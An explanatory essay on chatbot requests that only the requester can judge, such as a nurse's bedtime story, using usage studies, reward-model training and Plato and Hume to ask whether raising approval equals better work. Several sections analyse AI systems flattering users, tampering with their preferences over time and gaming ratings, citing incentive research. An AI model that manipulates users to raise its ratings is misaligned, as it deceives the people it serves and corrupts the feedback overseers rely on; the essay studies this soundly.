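# AI tasks where only the requesting user can say whether the result is good

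## Requests that only the requester can judge

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to requests. Many responses can be judged without knowing who asked, for example by checking whether a sum is correct or a translation keeps the meaning of the original. But when someone asks for a story, a name, advice or company, that person is usually the final judge of the response. Developers improve a model by measuring how well it performs, and for these requests they measure how people react.

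A *requester* is the person who asks an AI for a piece of work and stands to benefit from it. Four requests will serve as examples. A nurse coming off a late shift asks for a bedtime story of about 600 words, set in a lighthouse, in which nothing bad happens to the dog. She wants it for her own pleasure, and nobody else will read it. A man about to open a bicycle repair shop asks for ten possible names. An accountant describes her salary, savings and opinion of her manager, and asks whether she should resign. A widower says he has no plans for the evening and would like to talk.

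By contrast, a programmer who asks for a function that sorts invoices by due date can write the tests in advance. They might check that the function returns twenty specific invoices in the right order, and that it returns an empty list when given one instead of crashing. Anyone who runs the tests will get the same result, even a colleague who finds the code ugly. Tests miss some errors, and programmers disagree about style, but code that puts March invoices after April ones is wrong even if the programmer who requested it loves it.

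### What anyone can check, and what is left over

Other people can check some part of the result for each of the four requests. Anyone can count the words of the bedtime story, confirm that the dog survives and notice if the lighthouse keeper's name changes halfway through. A search will show whether another shop already uses one of the ten names. The accountant's notice period and the number of months her savings would cover are facts. There is least to check in the widower's evening, but if he asked for no advice and got some, a stranger could point to the line.

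Those checks don't settle whether this is the story the nurse wanted to fall asleep to, or whether the man would be happy to see that name over his door every morning. A stranger can guess, but the guess does not overrule the requester's answer.

Some checks on requester-judged work still depend on the requester's say-so. The nurse set the 600-word limit on her story, so she can waive it, and if she is delighted with a 900-word story, the extra 300 words are hardly a fault. The accountant, however, cannot waive her notice period, so that check applies whatever she feels about it.

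Some developers build this division into training. *RLMR* (2025) presents a method for training models on creative writing that uses one model to score literary quality and emotional expression and another to check format and word limits. The method keeps adjusting the weight between the two scores so that it always penalizes a draft that breaks a constraint, however well the draft reads. Performance on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, rose from 83.36% to 86.65%, and in side-by-side comparisons experts preferred the new method's writing 72.75% of the time. A program can verify most of the IFEval result, but the expert preferences came from people assessing writing they had not asked for.

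*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction in the categories OpenAI uses to sort its traffic. It separates "seeking information", where the answer should be the same for everybody, from "practical guidance", which depends on the user. For example, the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon is information, while a training plan that suits one runner's goals and fitness is guidance. Guidance consists mostly of *tailoring*, which means fitting work to what a particular requester likes, needs or asked for.

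A request can leave a lot open and still produce a result that people other than the requester can judge. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated on a five-point scale how much each type of output leaves to the model's own decisions. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while websites, games and presentations were among the types that scored high. Many different websites could be acceptable, but people other than the requester can recognize many of the bad ones, such as a site that fails to load or one where visitors can't find the opening hours.

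A wedding toast is a borderline case, because the best man requests it but the guests determine whether it is good. If he thinks the draft is perfect but nobody laughs at the joke about the bride's former boyfriend, the toast was bad. His approval of the draft was only a prediction of how the guests would respond, and it was wrong. The nurse's story doesn't depend on anyone else's response in this way. Anthropic's June figures suggest how much creative writing is for the requester and how much is for an audience. Over 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. The 13% that were for work tended to produce video scripts, screenplays and speeches, which have audiences. The split is rough, since plenty of fan fiction goes online for strangers to read.

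By this standard, two of the four opening examples fit the category less well than they seemed to. Customers will have their own view of the shop's name, and the accountant may judge the advice she received quite differently a year after acting on it. The story and the evening's conversation come closest to having the requester as their only judge.

### How a reaction reaches the system

Here, a *reaction* is any response the requester has to the work, such as a feeling, a rating, coming back the next day, or a judgement made months later. *Approval* is a favourable reaction that the requester expresses or the company records. If the nurse smiles and switches off the light, she has reacted, but the company doesn't learn of it.

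Companies have several ways to learn more about what users thought of an answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the simplest, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath every answer, which also share the conversation with the company. In a 2025 account of how it tests updates, OpenAI described giving a new version to a small group of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Chatterji and colleagues instead had a language model grade "interaction quality" from the conversation itself, without any button. The grader saw the user's message, what led up to it, and the next two messages, normally the chatbot's answer and the user's reply. The researchers describe the grade as a measure of user satisfaction, so in this measure quality and satisfaction are the same thing.

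The route from such records to the system's behaviour has three steps.

1. The company collects ratings. People press a thumb, or they see two answers to one request and pick the better.
2. A *reward model* learns to predict those ratings. It is a separate model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. With side-by-side choices, the usual method adjusts the numbers until the gaps between them match what people chose. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
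3. The system trains on the predictions. It writes a batch of answers to the same request and the reward model scores them. In one common variant, the one that *RLMR* uses, an algorithm then makes the kinds of answer that beat the batch's average more likely in future and the rest less likely.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters and can score millions of answers without anyone reading them. Its single score is fitted to all the raters' choices, so it reflects what people tend to approve of, which may not be what this nurse wants tonight.

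Code and mathematics can be graded without relying on how anyone feels about the result. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish training against a model that grades answers from training against a function that checks them against the true answer. A set of tests for the invoice program is the second kind. No such function exists for the part of the lighthouse story that only the nurse can judge.

Reactions can shape the output without training the system that writes it. The simplest way is to generate n drafts and keep the one that the reward model predicts will please most, which engineers call *best-of-n* selection. If the drafts vary at random, the reward model will on average rank the winner above a share n/(n + 1) of everything the system might have written, which is half for a single draft, 80% for the best of four, and 94% for the best of sixteen. The reward model's mistakes also affect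 the choice. If it overrates sentimental endings, the best of sixteen will tend to be more sentimental than the best of four. When the nurse asks for four versions and chooses one herself, the choice reflects her own judgment rather than the reward model's prediction.

A system can also remember the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as a system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. That information may not have been in the training data. It is supplied as text alongside the request, so the same model gives different people different answers. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared two personalised chatbots with a control that remembered nothing from one day to the next. One received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. The other received a profile that a language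 model had written from a long questionnaire, turning a score of four out of five on some trait into a phrase such as "often stays on task".

The study's 992 participants discussed relationships with one of these chatbots every day for five days. How close, competent and useful people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though people with a personalised chatbot did differ in how they sought advice and shared information. This is some reason to doubt that memory makes a large difference, though the study covered only five days and one subject. Memory would still help with the bedtime story, because any writer would benefit from a note that the nurse likes the sea, hates cliffhangers and once had a spaniel.

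The methods are easy to combine. A company can train a model on everyone's ratings, add the nurse's profile to the request, generate sixteen drafts and show her the one with the highest predicted score.

### How common these requests are

The companies' usage studies give some idea of scale, but none counts requests that only the requester can judge. They count topics, and each defines its categories differently. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for "affective" conversations, which people start because of an emotional or psychological need, and excluded story writing. Anthropic's 2026 study of guidance included only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, while Anthropic's June report sorted conversations by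 their main output.

| Use | Share | Where and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and ideas | about 29% of messages | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% of messages | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Games and role play | 0.4% of messages | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Chatterji and colleagues |
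| Affective conversations | 2.9% of conversations | Claude, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Companionship and roleplay | under 0.5% of conversations | Claude, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Personal guidance | about 6% of conversations | Claude, March–April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Guidance as the main output | 11% of conversations | Claude, June 2026 report | Anthropic |

Advice is clearly the largest of these uses, though the 29% figure overstates its share here, because more than a third of that category is tutoring, where much of the content has right answers. Questions like the accountant's are fairly common. Work and careers accounted for 26% of Claude's personal-guidance conversations, or roughly one in every 65 conversations overall. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, found that health was the leading topic on mobile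 phones and that people wanted advice as well as information. The ranking of uses seems stable, as OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reports more than a billion ChatGPT users, still lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses.

Fiction, personal reflection and role play are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic by comparison, but they still came to something like 100 million messages a day in June 2025, out of about 2.6 billion.

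The shares also depend heavily on the product. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay and warns that platforms built for companionship may see very different patterns. *State of AI* (2026) reports an "outsized popularity of creative roleplay" on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The study covers over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and counting tokens gives more weight to long sessions, which may explain part of the contrast. A widely read 2025 ranking put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think that its sample, gathered by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, was probably unrepresentative, and the companies' own logs support this view for general-purpose chatbots.

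### Rigging a test and pleasing a reader

A program that cannot sort invoices might still pass its tests by recognising the twenty test invoices and printing a memorised order, even though it is useless. People can call this cheating because the program's job is to sort invoices, which is different from scoring well on the test.

Suppose a system is writing a story for a nurse, and it has learned from a million ratings and her own history that she reliably gives a thumbs-up when the last paragraph has a spaniel asleep by the stove. It therefore adds one. The system may have found a trick for getting her approval, or it may have learned what she likes in a story, and it is not obvious that these are different. Because only she can judge the story, making it better and making her like it more seem to be the same task.

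The accountant's case looks easier to judge than the nurse's. Anthropic counts it as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, when Claude tells someone that resigning tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", because what people want to hear in the moment may harm them in the long run. The accountant will eventually find out whether the advice was good, for instance when the rent is due. Nothing that happens later will test the nurse's bedtime story, so the only measure of it is whether she likes it when she reads it.

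Most people would still say that a system could manipulate her, meaning influence her illegitimately by some means other than force or honest persuasion. They would be more confident about the widower, because the system keeping him company for the evening might be working to keep him there until two in the morning. But if the requester's reaction is the measure of a good result, it is unclear what "manipulating the reaction" would mean.

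## The argument that better work and more approval are the same thing

The nurse's bedtime story seems to leave no gap between pleasing her and doing the job well. Spelled out as an argument, that impression leads somewhere uncomfortable:

1. The requester's reaction fixes how good the work is for that requester.
2. To improve the work is to raise its quality.
3. So to improve the work is to raise the requester's reaction.
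4. A system that optimises for reactions has reason to use whatever raises them, and manipulation sometimes does.
5. So no objective can reward improvement without also rewarding manipulation.

Line 3 is the *identity claim* that, for requests only the requester can judge, making the work better and raising the requester's approval are the same thing. The first two lines support only a claim about reactions, and a company can optimise only the reactions it records. Better records would narrow the gap between recorded reactions and actual approval, so this is not the argument's most interesting weakness. Line 5 is a strong conclusion because it covers every possible way of scoring the system.

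### Where the objections land

The obvious objection is to premise 1, since people often misjudge stories. At one in the morning the nurse might give a thumbs-down to a story she would love on a Sunday afternoon, and it seems odd to conclude that the story was bad at one o'clock. But critics who object this way usually replace one reaction with another, such as her judgement when rested or her verdict a month later. The argument can then be restated with that reaction in premise 1, and a system can try to influence that reaction too. To avoid this, a critic has to hold that something other than the nurse's reactions makes the story good for her, and say what that is for a story nobody else will read.

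Premise 2 is close to a definition, so there is little to gain by denying it. The step from premises 1 and 2 to line 3 is much weaker. A tailor can make a loose suit fit by altering it or by feeding the customer until he gains weight. Both improve the fit, but only the first improves the suit. Line 3 follows only if the person who reacts stays the same, and the argument does not include that premise.

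Premise 4 is partly a claim about how systems behave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) provides useful terms for describing this. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* if the training method keeps the system from detecting this, for example by counting only immediate results, and *revealed* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive only if it behaves that way. It may not do so because the behaviour is too hard to learn, training ended too soon, or other incentives outweigh this one.

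*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system's incentives to manipulate people also depend on its power to influence them. The evidence on that power is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some studies find personalisation adds about three percentage points to persuasiveness, while others find small effects or none. It also warns that training on human feedback "may reward models for manipulating users", and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. But line 5 is about what objectives reward, so it requires only that the incentive exist, and a system that never learns to manipulate is not a counterexample.

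Another objection is to line 5. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) asked when a system that makes a single decision has reason to control something in the world. One of their examples is a program that chooses social media posts to get clicks. It can have a *control incentive* on the user's opinions only if the posts change those opinions and the changed opinions affect the score. Designers can do little about the first condition. They can remove the second by rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, so that changing the user's mind doesn't raise the score. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the program would still have reason to deliver content that people want. This objective seems to reward improvement without rewarding manipulation.

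It requires that the model's predictions exclude the effect of changed opinions, but developers commonly build such models from past clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that a recommender trained against such a model may still adapt to the way its recommendations influence people. The experiments in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) used a related method to remove a simulated recommender's incentive to manipulate preferences, and showed that removing this incentive does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment. Line 5 is therefore too strong as written, but the objectives that count against it are hard to build properly.

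### The reader who is supposed to stay the same

The requester's rating of a piece of work *a* is R(a, θ′), where θ′ is her state after receiving it. Her state includes anything that affects her verdict, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. The work affects the rating directly, as the thing she rates, and indirectly, as one of the causes of θ′. If θ′ always equalled θ, her state beforehand, the system could raise the rating only by supplying work that she would like better as she already is, and line 3 would follow. But if the work can change θ′, the system can also raise the rating by altering her tastes, beliefs or mood.

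Suppose the nurse rates her lighthouse story 6 out of 10, and three systems each get the rating up to 8.

One system fixes the ending, in which the keeper goes to bed while a boat is still missing, by having the boat return. The user gives the new version an 8. She would have given it the same score by the standards she started with, and she still agrees with that score a week later.

Another AI leaves the story unchanged and compliments the user. It tells her that few readers would notice the detail about the tide tables, and that she has an unusually good ear. She gives that evening's story an 8. By her original standards it is still a 6, which is the rating she gives it a week later, once the effect of the compliments has worn off.

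The last one takes months. From January it gives her the same plot every night: a storm, a stranger at the door, soup. In January she would have given such a story 5, a little less than the one she had. By June the system has changed her taste, and she looks forward to the soup and gives the story 8. She gives it 8 again a week later because the change has lasted. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls the equivalent in media recommendation *user tampering*, meaning a recommender's strategic manipulation of someone's opinions, through its suggestions, to increase long-term engagement.

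Call the first story and her original state a₀ and θ₀, and the later story and state a₁ and θ₁. The rise in her rating then splits into two parts:

R(a₁, θ₁) − R(a₀, θ₀) = [R(a₁, θ₀) − R(a₀, θ₀)] + [R(a₁, θ₁) − R(a₁, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the work by her original standards. The second is the contribution of the change in her.

| How the rating got from 6 to 8 | On the night | By her original standards | A week later | Gain from the work | Gain from the changed reader |
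|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ending | 8 | 8 | 8 | +2 | 0 |
| Flattery | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| Months of formula | 8 | 5 | 8 | −1 | +3 |

If better work and more approval are the same thing, then the three rows are equal. Having the user judge the result again after a week exposes the flattery but not the formula. Judging it by her original standards exposes both, which makes those standards appealing as the official test.

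But suppose the system had instead spent those months on slow, nearly plotless stories, of a kind the nurse would have rated 5 in January and came to love by June. The numbers would be exactly the same as with the formula, and plenty of people would say the system had done her a favour. The split is also less neutral than it looks, because it uses her January standards. If in June she would give the original story only 4, then the formula story is four points better by her June standards, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one set of standards to the other.

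### A model in which people change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of this difficulty. The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards is a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function that scores every step. The system's rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in, and let the system's actions move the person from one θ to another. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

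Their main example is Bob, whom the system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories at each step. Bob initially rates being left alone 10 and being shown conspiracy theories −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who rates conspiracy theories 100 and being left alone −100. If we add up the ratings Bob gives at each step, leaving him alone earns 20 over two steps, while converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100. Converting him then has the higher total, and its advantage grows with more steps, but no policy is best by both his original ratings and his ratings as a believer.

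To say that the system influenced Bob, one needs something to compare him with. Carroll and colleagues proceed in three steps:

- The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of states of mind that the person would pass through if the system did nothing.
- A policy *influences* the person if that distribution differs under the policy. In symbols, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop), where π is the policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.
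- An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's path alone, there is no such incentive.

These definitions cover influence whether or not it is bad. A tutor who gives a pupil a taste for geometry, for example, influences the pupil. Unlike the control incentive of Carey and colleagues, the definitions also cover accidental influence. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to shift people's preferences.

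The comparison with doing nothing is awkward for a chatbot, because if the nurse gets no story tonight, she may read a paperback, and that will shape her taste too. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but think the comparison is still useful for theory.

Counting the person's state as part of the situation would keep the standard model's single reward function, but the argument for replacing that model would still apply. The modeler would have to either choose which of the person's states scores the result, without justifying the choice, or leave the choice open. Writing R(a, θ′), for example, means scoring the result by the nurse's state after the work has affected her.

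Another of their examples shows how much can go wrong when the system adds up ratings as they come in. A person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for interference. After an interference, the same person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for more interference. The person still prefers being left alone by five points, but both ratings have risen by 20. Given enough steps, the system therefore keeps interfering until the last one, because it collects 20s where it would otherwise collect 5s. A defender of the identity claim could answer that the changed person enjoys every step more, and that may be right. But the extra enjoyment would then come from changing the person, and the system would still have kept choosing the action that the person considered worse both before and after the change.

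### How far ahead the system looks

Researchers have disagreed about whether systems that plan further ahead are more or less likely to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up its score.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that trains over ten steps cannot learn a kind that takes fifty. It also gives the later gains from influence time to exceed the early losses. In the nurse's case, suppose the system can earn at most 6 a night by her January standards, and she takes sixty nights to come to like the formula. The formula earns 5 a night during that time and 8 afterwards. A system that uses it is sixty points behind on night 60 and catches up on night 90. To maximize its total rating, the system should therefore change her taste if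 it counts a year of ratings, but not if it counts only a month.

A general theorem covers a simple class of cases, with finitely many situations, no chance events, and two states of mind, the second of which is permanent. If the changed person can yield a higher long-run average rating than the best policy that never changes them, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person. Any ratings lost in making the change are lost once, while the higher ratings continue. The gain from influence depends on how well the system could do without it, so a system that writes badly has more reason to change its reader. One that can write endings worth 8 by her January standards has nothing to gain from the formula.

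The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can expose harms that a short one hides. Clickbait gets the next click but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender that counts only the next click will serve it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could in principle also let a recommender use slower strategies, such as encouraging addictive use.

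### Eight ways to choose whose rating counts

A better choice of judge might settle the matter if changing the horizon does not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step. They test these objectives on Bob and on Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does not pursue it on his own. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life, scoring it at −10 points per step.

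| Objective | Who does the scoring | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step scores that step | Converts Bob, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end scores every step | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start scores every step | Keeps a believer a believer; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
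| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now scores the next step only | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind scores everything | Someone has to choose it, and the choice may be wrong |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

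The initial reward judges results by the person's original standards, the test that seemed promising for the nurse. Derek's case shows that this reward can create its own incentives to influence people, because what a person wants now may include becoming someone who will hate the result. It can also lock people into what they first wanted. If Bob had been a believer when he first used the system, it would work to keep him one, even if he later began to doubt.

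ParetoUD is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A policy passes if every reachable version of the person thinks it at least as good as doing nothing, and if no other policy that meets this first condition is better for one version and no worse for the rest. Inaction always meets the first condition. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the criterion would therefore often recommend inaction in real settings. That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

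The bedtime story suggests the opposite worry, that a rule designed to be cautious permits a good deal when doing nothing is a poor option. Suppose every version of the nurse rates an evening without a story at 3. The January nurse rates the formula stories at 5 and the June nurse rates them at 8, so both prefer them to no story. Only a policy that scored at least as high with both, and higher with one, could rule them out.

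Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err towards unwanted influence or are too averse to risk. Their very small examples are enough to show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would. The failure of eight objectives also doesn't show that a ninth must fail, and the researchers say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Their results give line 5 some support but fall well short of proving it.

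Another example shows why the researchers are pessimistic. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but when she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Most people who object to converting Bob will be less sure about nudging Diana, and some will favour it, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The nurse faced the same problem with the formula and the slow stories. The researchers acknowledge that a richer model might distinguish such cases. Its builders would first have to decide which facts matter, such as whether the change came about through deception or practice.

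Kanwal and Tran take that approach. They hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad, and that designers should limit *how* a system may change people. One proposed limit caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another caps how much the person, at the end, would reject what happened. The second limit alone would allow the formula, since the June nurse has no complaints, so the approach depends heavily on the other limits.

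### Whether a single exchange escapes the problem

Most of these examples unfold over time, and the problem would be easier to avoid if it arose only that way. If the nurse makes one request, reads the result and rates it, the system doesn't have months to train her taste, so it can't gain her approval by doing so. Similarly, a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes, though a capable one might do so over many steps.

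It does not rule out the flattery. The compliments reach the nurse before she rates the story, so the score is already R(a, θ′) and not R(a, θ). Carey and colleagues stated their two conditions for a single decision, and both can hold here, because the work changes the reader before she scores it. She cannot avoid this by rating the story before she reads it, since she has to read it to have an opinion. She also asked for some of the change, since a bedtime story that had no effect on her would be a poor one.

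Chatbot developers commonly train on ratings of single answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues interpret this method in two ways. If the whole answer counts as one step, it resembles the myopic reward. If each word counts as a step, it resembles the final reward, because the answer shapes the rater's opinion as they read, and they then judge the whole answer by that opinion. Under the second interpretation, flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out awkward information can all raise the rating. The rater is usually not the eventual user, so the direct incentive is to influence raters, but the chatbot can carry habits that worked on raters into its answers to the nurse.

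A reward model that chooses among several drafts can still favour compliments, even though the nurse reads nothing until the choice is made. The model learned from people who rated answers after reading them. If compliments raised those ratings, the model will predict higher ratings for drafts that contain them.

Single exchanges also don't show problems that appear later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, where an AI that seeks a relationship with its user looks most appealing.

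A system that seems to consider one step at a time may in effect plan ahead. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much watching it was likely to produce over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a system that keeps choosing items by their predicted long-term results and retraining its predictor on what happens will end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead. A chatbot company that trains on single answers but keeps whichever version brings people back the following week may be doing something similar, in which case the formula is available again.

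## Which of the requester's reactions counts

The argument's first premise was that the requester's reaction fixes how good the work is for that requester, which can mean two things. The nurse's reaction might be *evidence* that the story is good, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Or it might *make* the story good, as votes make someone the winner of an election. The identity claim needs the second meaning. If the reaction is only evidence, the argument fails, because a system that raises her rating without improving the story has made the rating unreliable.

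The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The answer is easy for a sum, since people accept that 7 + 5 = 12 because it is true. But for a bedtime story that nobody else will read, it is hard to name anything that could make it good except that the nurse likes it, or would like it.

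The words "or would like it" are important. Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if its definition mentions the responses of suitable people in suitable conditions. The general form is that x is F if and only if people of kind S would have response R to x in conditions C. Colour is the usual example. On this view, a tomato is red if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, so it is still red in the dark. Elections are similar because votes determine the winner, but only votes that weren't bought count.

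One can accept that the nurse's responses make the story good and still deny that every way of raising her rating improves it. Whether a higher rating means a better story depends on which of her responses counts, in which conditions, and from which version of her. A definition of a good story that excluded manipulated responses would block the claim that raising her rating is the same as improving the story. But if manipulation is defined as raising her rating without improving the story, the two definitions are circular.

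### One poem, five reactions

Suppose the nurse asks for a twelve-line poem about her ward at night. Over the following year she reacts to it in several ways.

| Reaction | What it is | How the poem does |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pleasure | What she feels while reading | At one in the morning, tired, she cries at the last line |
| Rating | What she records | Thumbs-up, within seconds |
| Continued use | Whether she comes back | She asks for three more poems that week and never reopens this one |
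| Considered judgement | Her verdict after attention, with the relevant facts known and no pressure | On Sunday she recognises the last line from sympathy cards and thinks the poem mediocre |
| Later endorsement | Her verdict after living with the work or its consequences | A year on, she has left the ward, and the line about the drugs trolley brings it all back. She would not part with the poem |

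The poem's wording stays the same throughout. A company will usually have only her rating and the record of her visits. Both are favourable here, but the visits reflect her interest in poems in general more than her opinion of this one.

The requester's verdict a year later makes it harder to believe that her considered judgement is the real one and her other reactions are approximations of it. She may have been wrong on Sunday, when she was looking for faults and overlooked the trolley. Or she may have been right, and now values the poem as a souvenir, as she might value a bad photograph of a friend. Her own report won't settle which, since she would say "I see now how good it is" in either case. Other things, including the system, could also have influenced her during that year. Later endorsement has the clearest advantage where time brings new facts, as when people act on advice and find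 out what happens.

### The doctor, the pastry cook and the jury of boys

Of the five reactions, immediate pleasure has the oldest case against it. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates argues that rhetoric, cookery, cosmetics and sophistry are all branches of what he calls flattery. Each imitates a genuine art that cares for the body or the soul, but produces only the look or feeling of a good condition. Cosmetics imitates physical training, cookery medicine, sophistry lawmaking, and rhetoric justice.

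Plato's Socrates objects that flattery "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", and that its practitioners cannot explain what they apply or why it works. Cooks, for example, rely on routine and on remembering what has usually pleased. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of boys, or of men as foolish as boys, over who understands good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death.

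The second charge fits a reward model rather well, since the model predicts approval from past approval without a theory of why people approved. But that alone is a weak complaint, because a model could also learn from records of who recovered without a theory of why they did, and a patient would still be glad to have its predictions. The first charge is more serious. Later in the dialogue, Socrates gets Callicles, a young politician, to agree that people should pursue pleasant things for the sake of good ones, and that telling good pleasures from bad takes professional skill.

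The trial is persuasive because everyone already accepts that health exists, that doctors know about it, and that boys would choose cake over it. The accountant's question about resigning has the same structure. Like the cook, an adviser who tells her only to follow her heart offers what pleases her without regard to what is good for her.

Socrates also classes flute-playing and harp-playing in contests as flattery, because they aim only at pleasure, but it is not clear what the musician has neglected. The obvious reply is that where pleasure is the purpose, there is no separate "best" to ignore. Heldke, in *Do You Really Know How to Cook?*, makes much the same point about the cook. Plato assumes, without showing it, that cookery must aim at bodily health, real or pretended. Failing to improve health is a fault in a dessert only if the person who ordered it wanted it for their health.

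Callicles replies with a much stronger claim, that the pleasant and the good are the same. Socrates answers that a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking at once. Nobody can fare well and badly at the same time, he argues, so enjoyment and faring well must be different. One could object that people often fare well in one respect and badly in another. In any case, the nurse doesn't need Callicles' theory, because she can agree that pleasure isn't the whole of a good life and still have asked only for a pleasant story.

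The more modest reply has limits too. Heldke doubts that we would credit a cook with doing her job if her food made people happy while slowly poisoning them, and a bedtime story that keeps the nurse up until four has failed in a similar way. Heldke also suggests that understanding a complex flavour is a pleasure that might improve the person who has it. If so, pleasures differ in more than amount, and saying that the story is for pleasure doesn't settle which pleasure the nurse wanted. The easiest pleasure to supply may well be the one that gets her thumbs-up soonest.

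### Hume's good judge

David Hume agreed that beauty exists only in the mind, but he still thought people could judge it badly. His essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) begins with the opposing view, that "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Hume answers that nobody believes this when two works differ greatly in quality. He thought ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

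Hume's solution is close to what philosophers now call response-dependence. He thinks a sound judge in sound conditions sets the standard of beauty, and he compares this to flavour and colour. A man with a fever does not insist that he can judge flavours, and we call the colour an object has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if colour is only an appearance.

Hume illustrates sound judgment with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is empty, someone finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume calls this ability to detect small ingredients *delicacy*. His other four marks of a good judge are good sense, practice in the art, comparison with other works, and freedom from prejudice. He also insists on more than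 one reading, because the first comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" and some florid beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. The nurse's tears at the sympathy-card line would fit this account.

For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste, which seems to let critics rather than the nurse decide whether the bedtime story is good. But Hume also argues that a speaker addresses a particular audience, and that a critic from another country has to put himself in that audience's place to judge the speech. By the same reasoning, a critic of the lighthouse story has to read it as a tired woman who likes dogs would.

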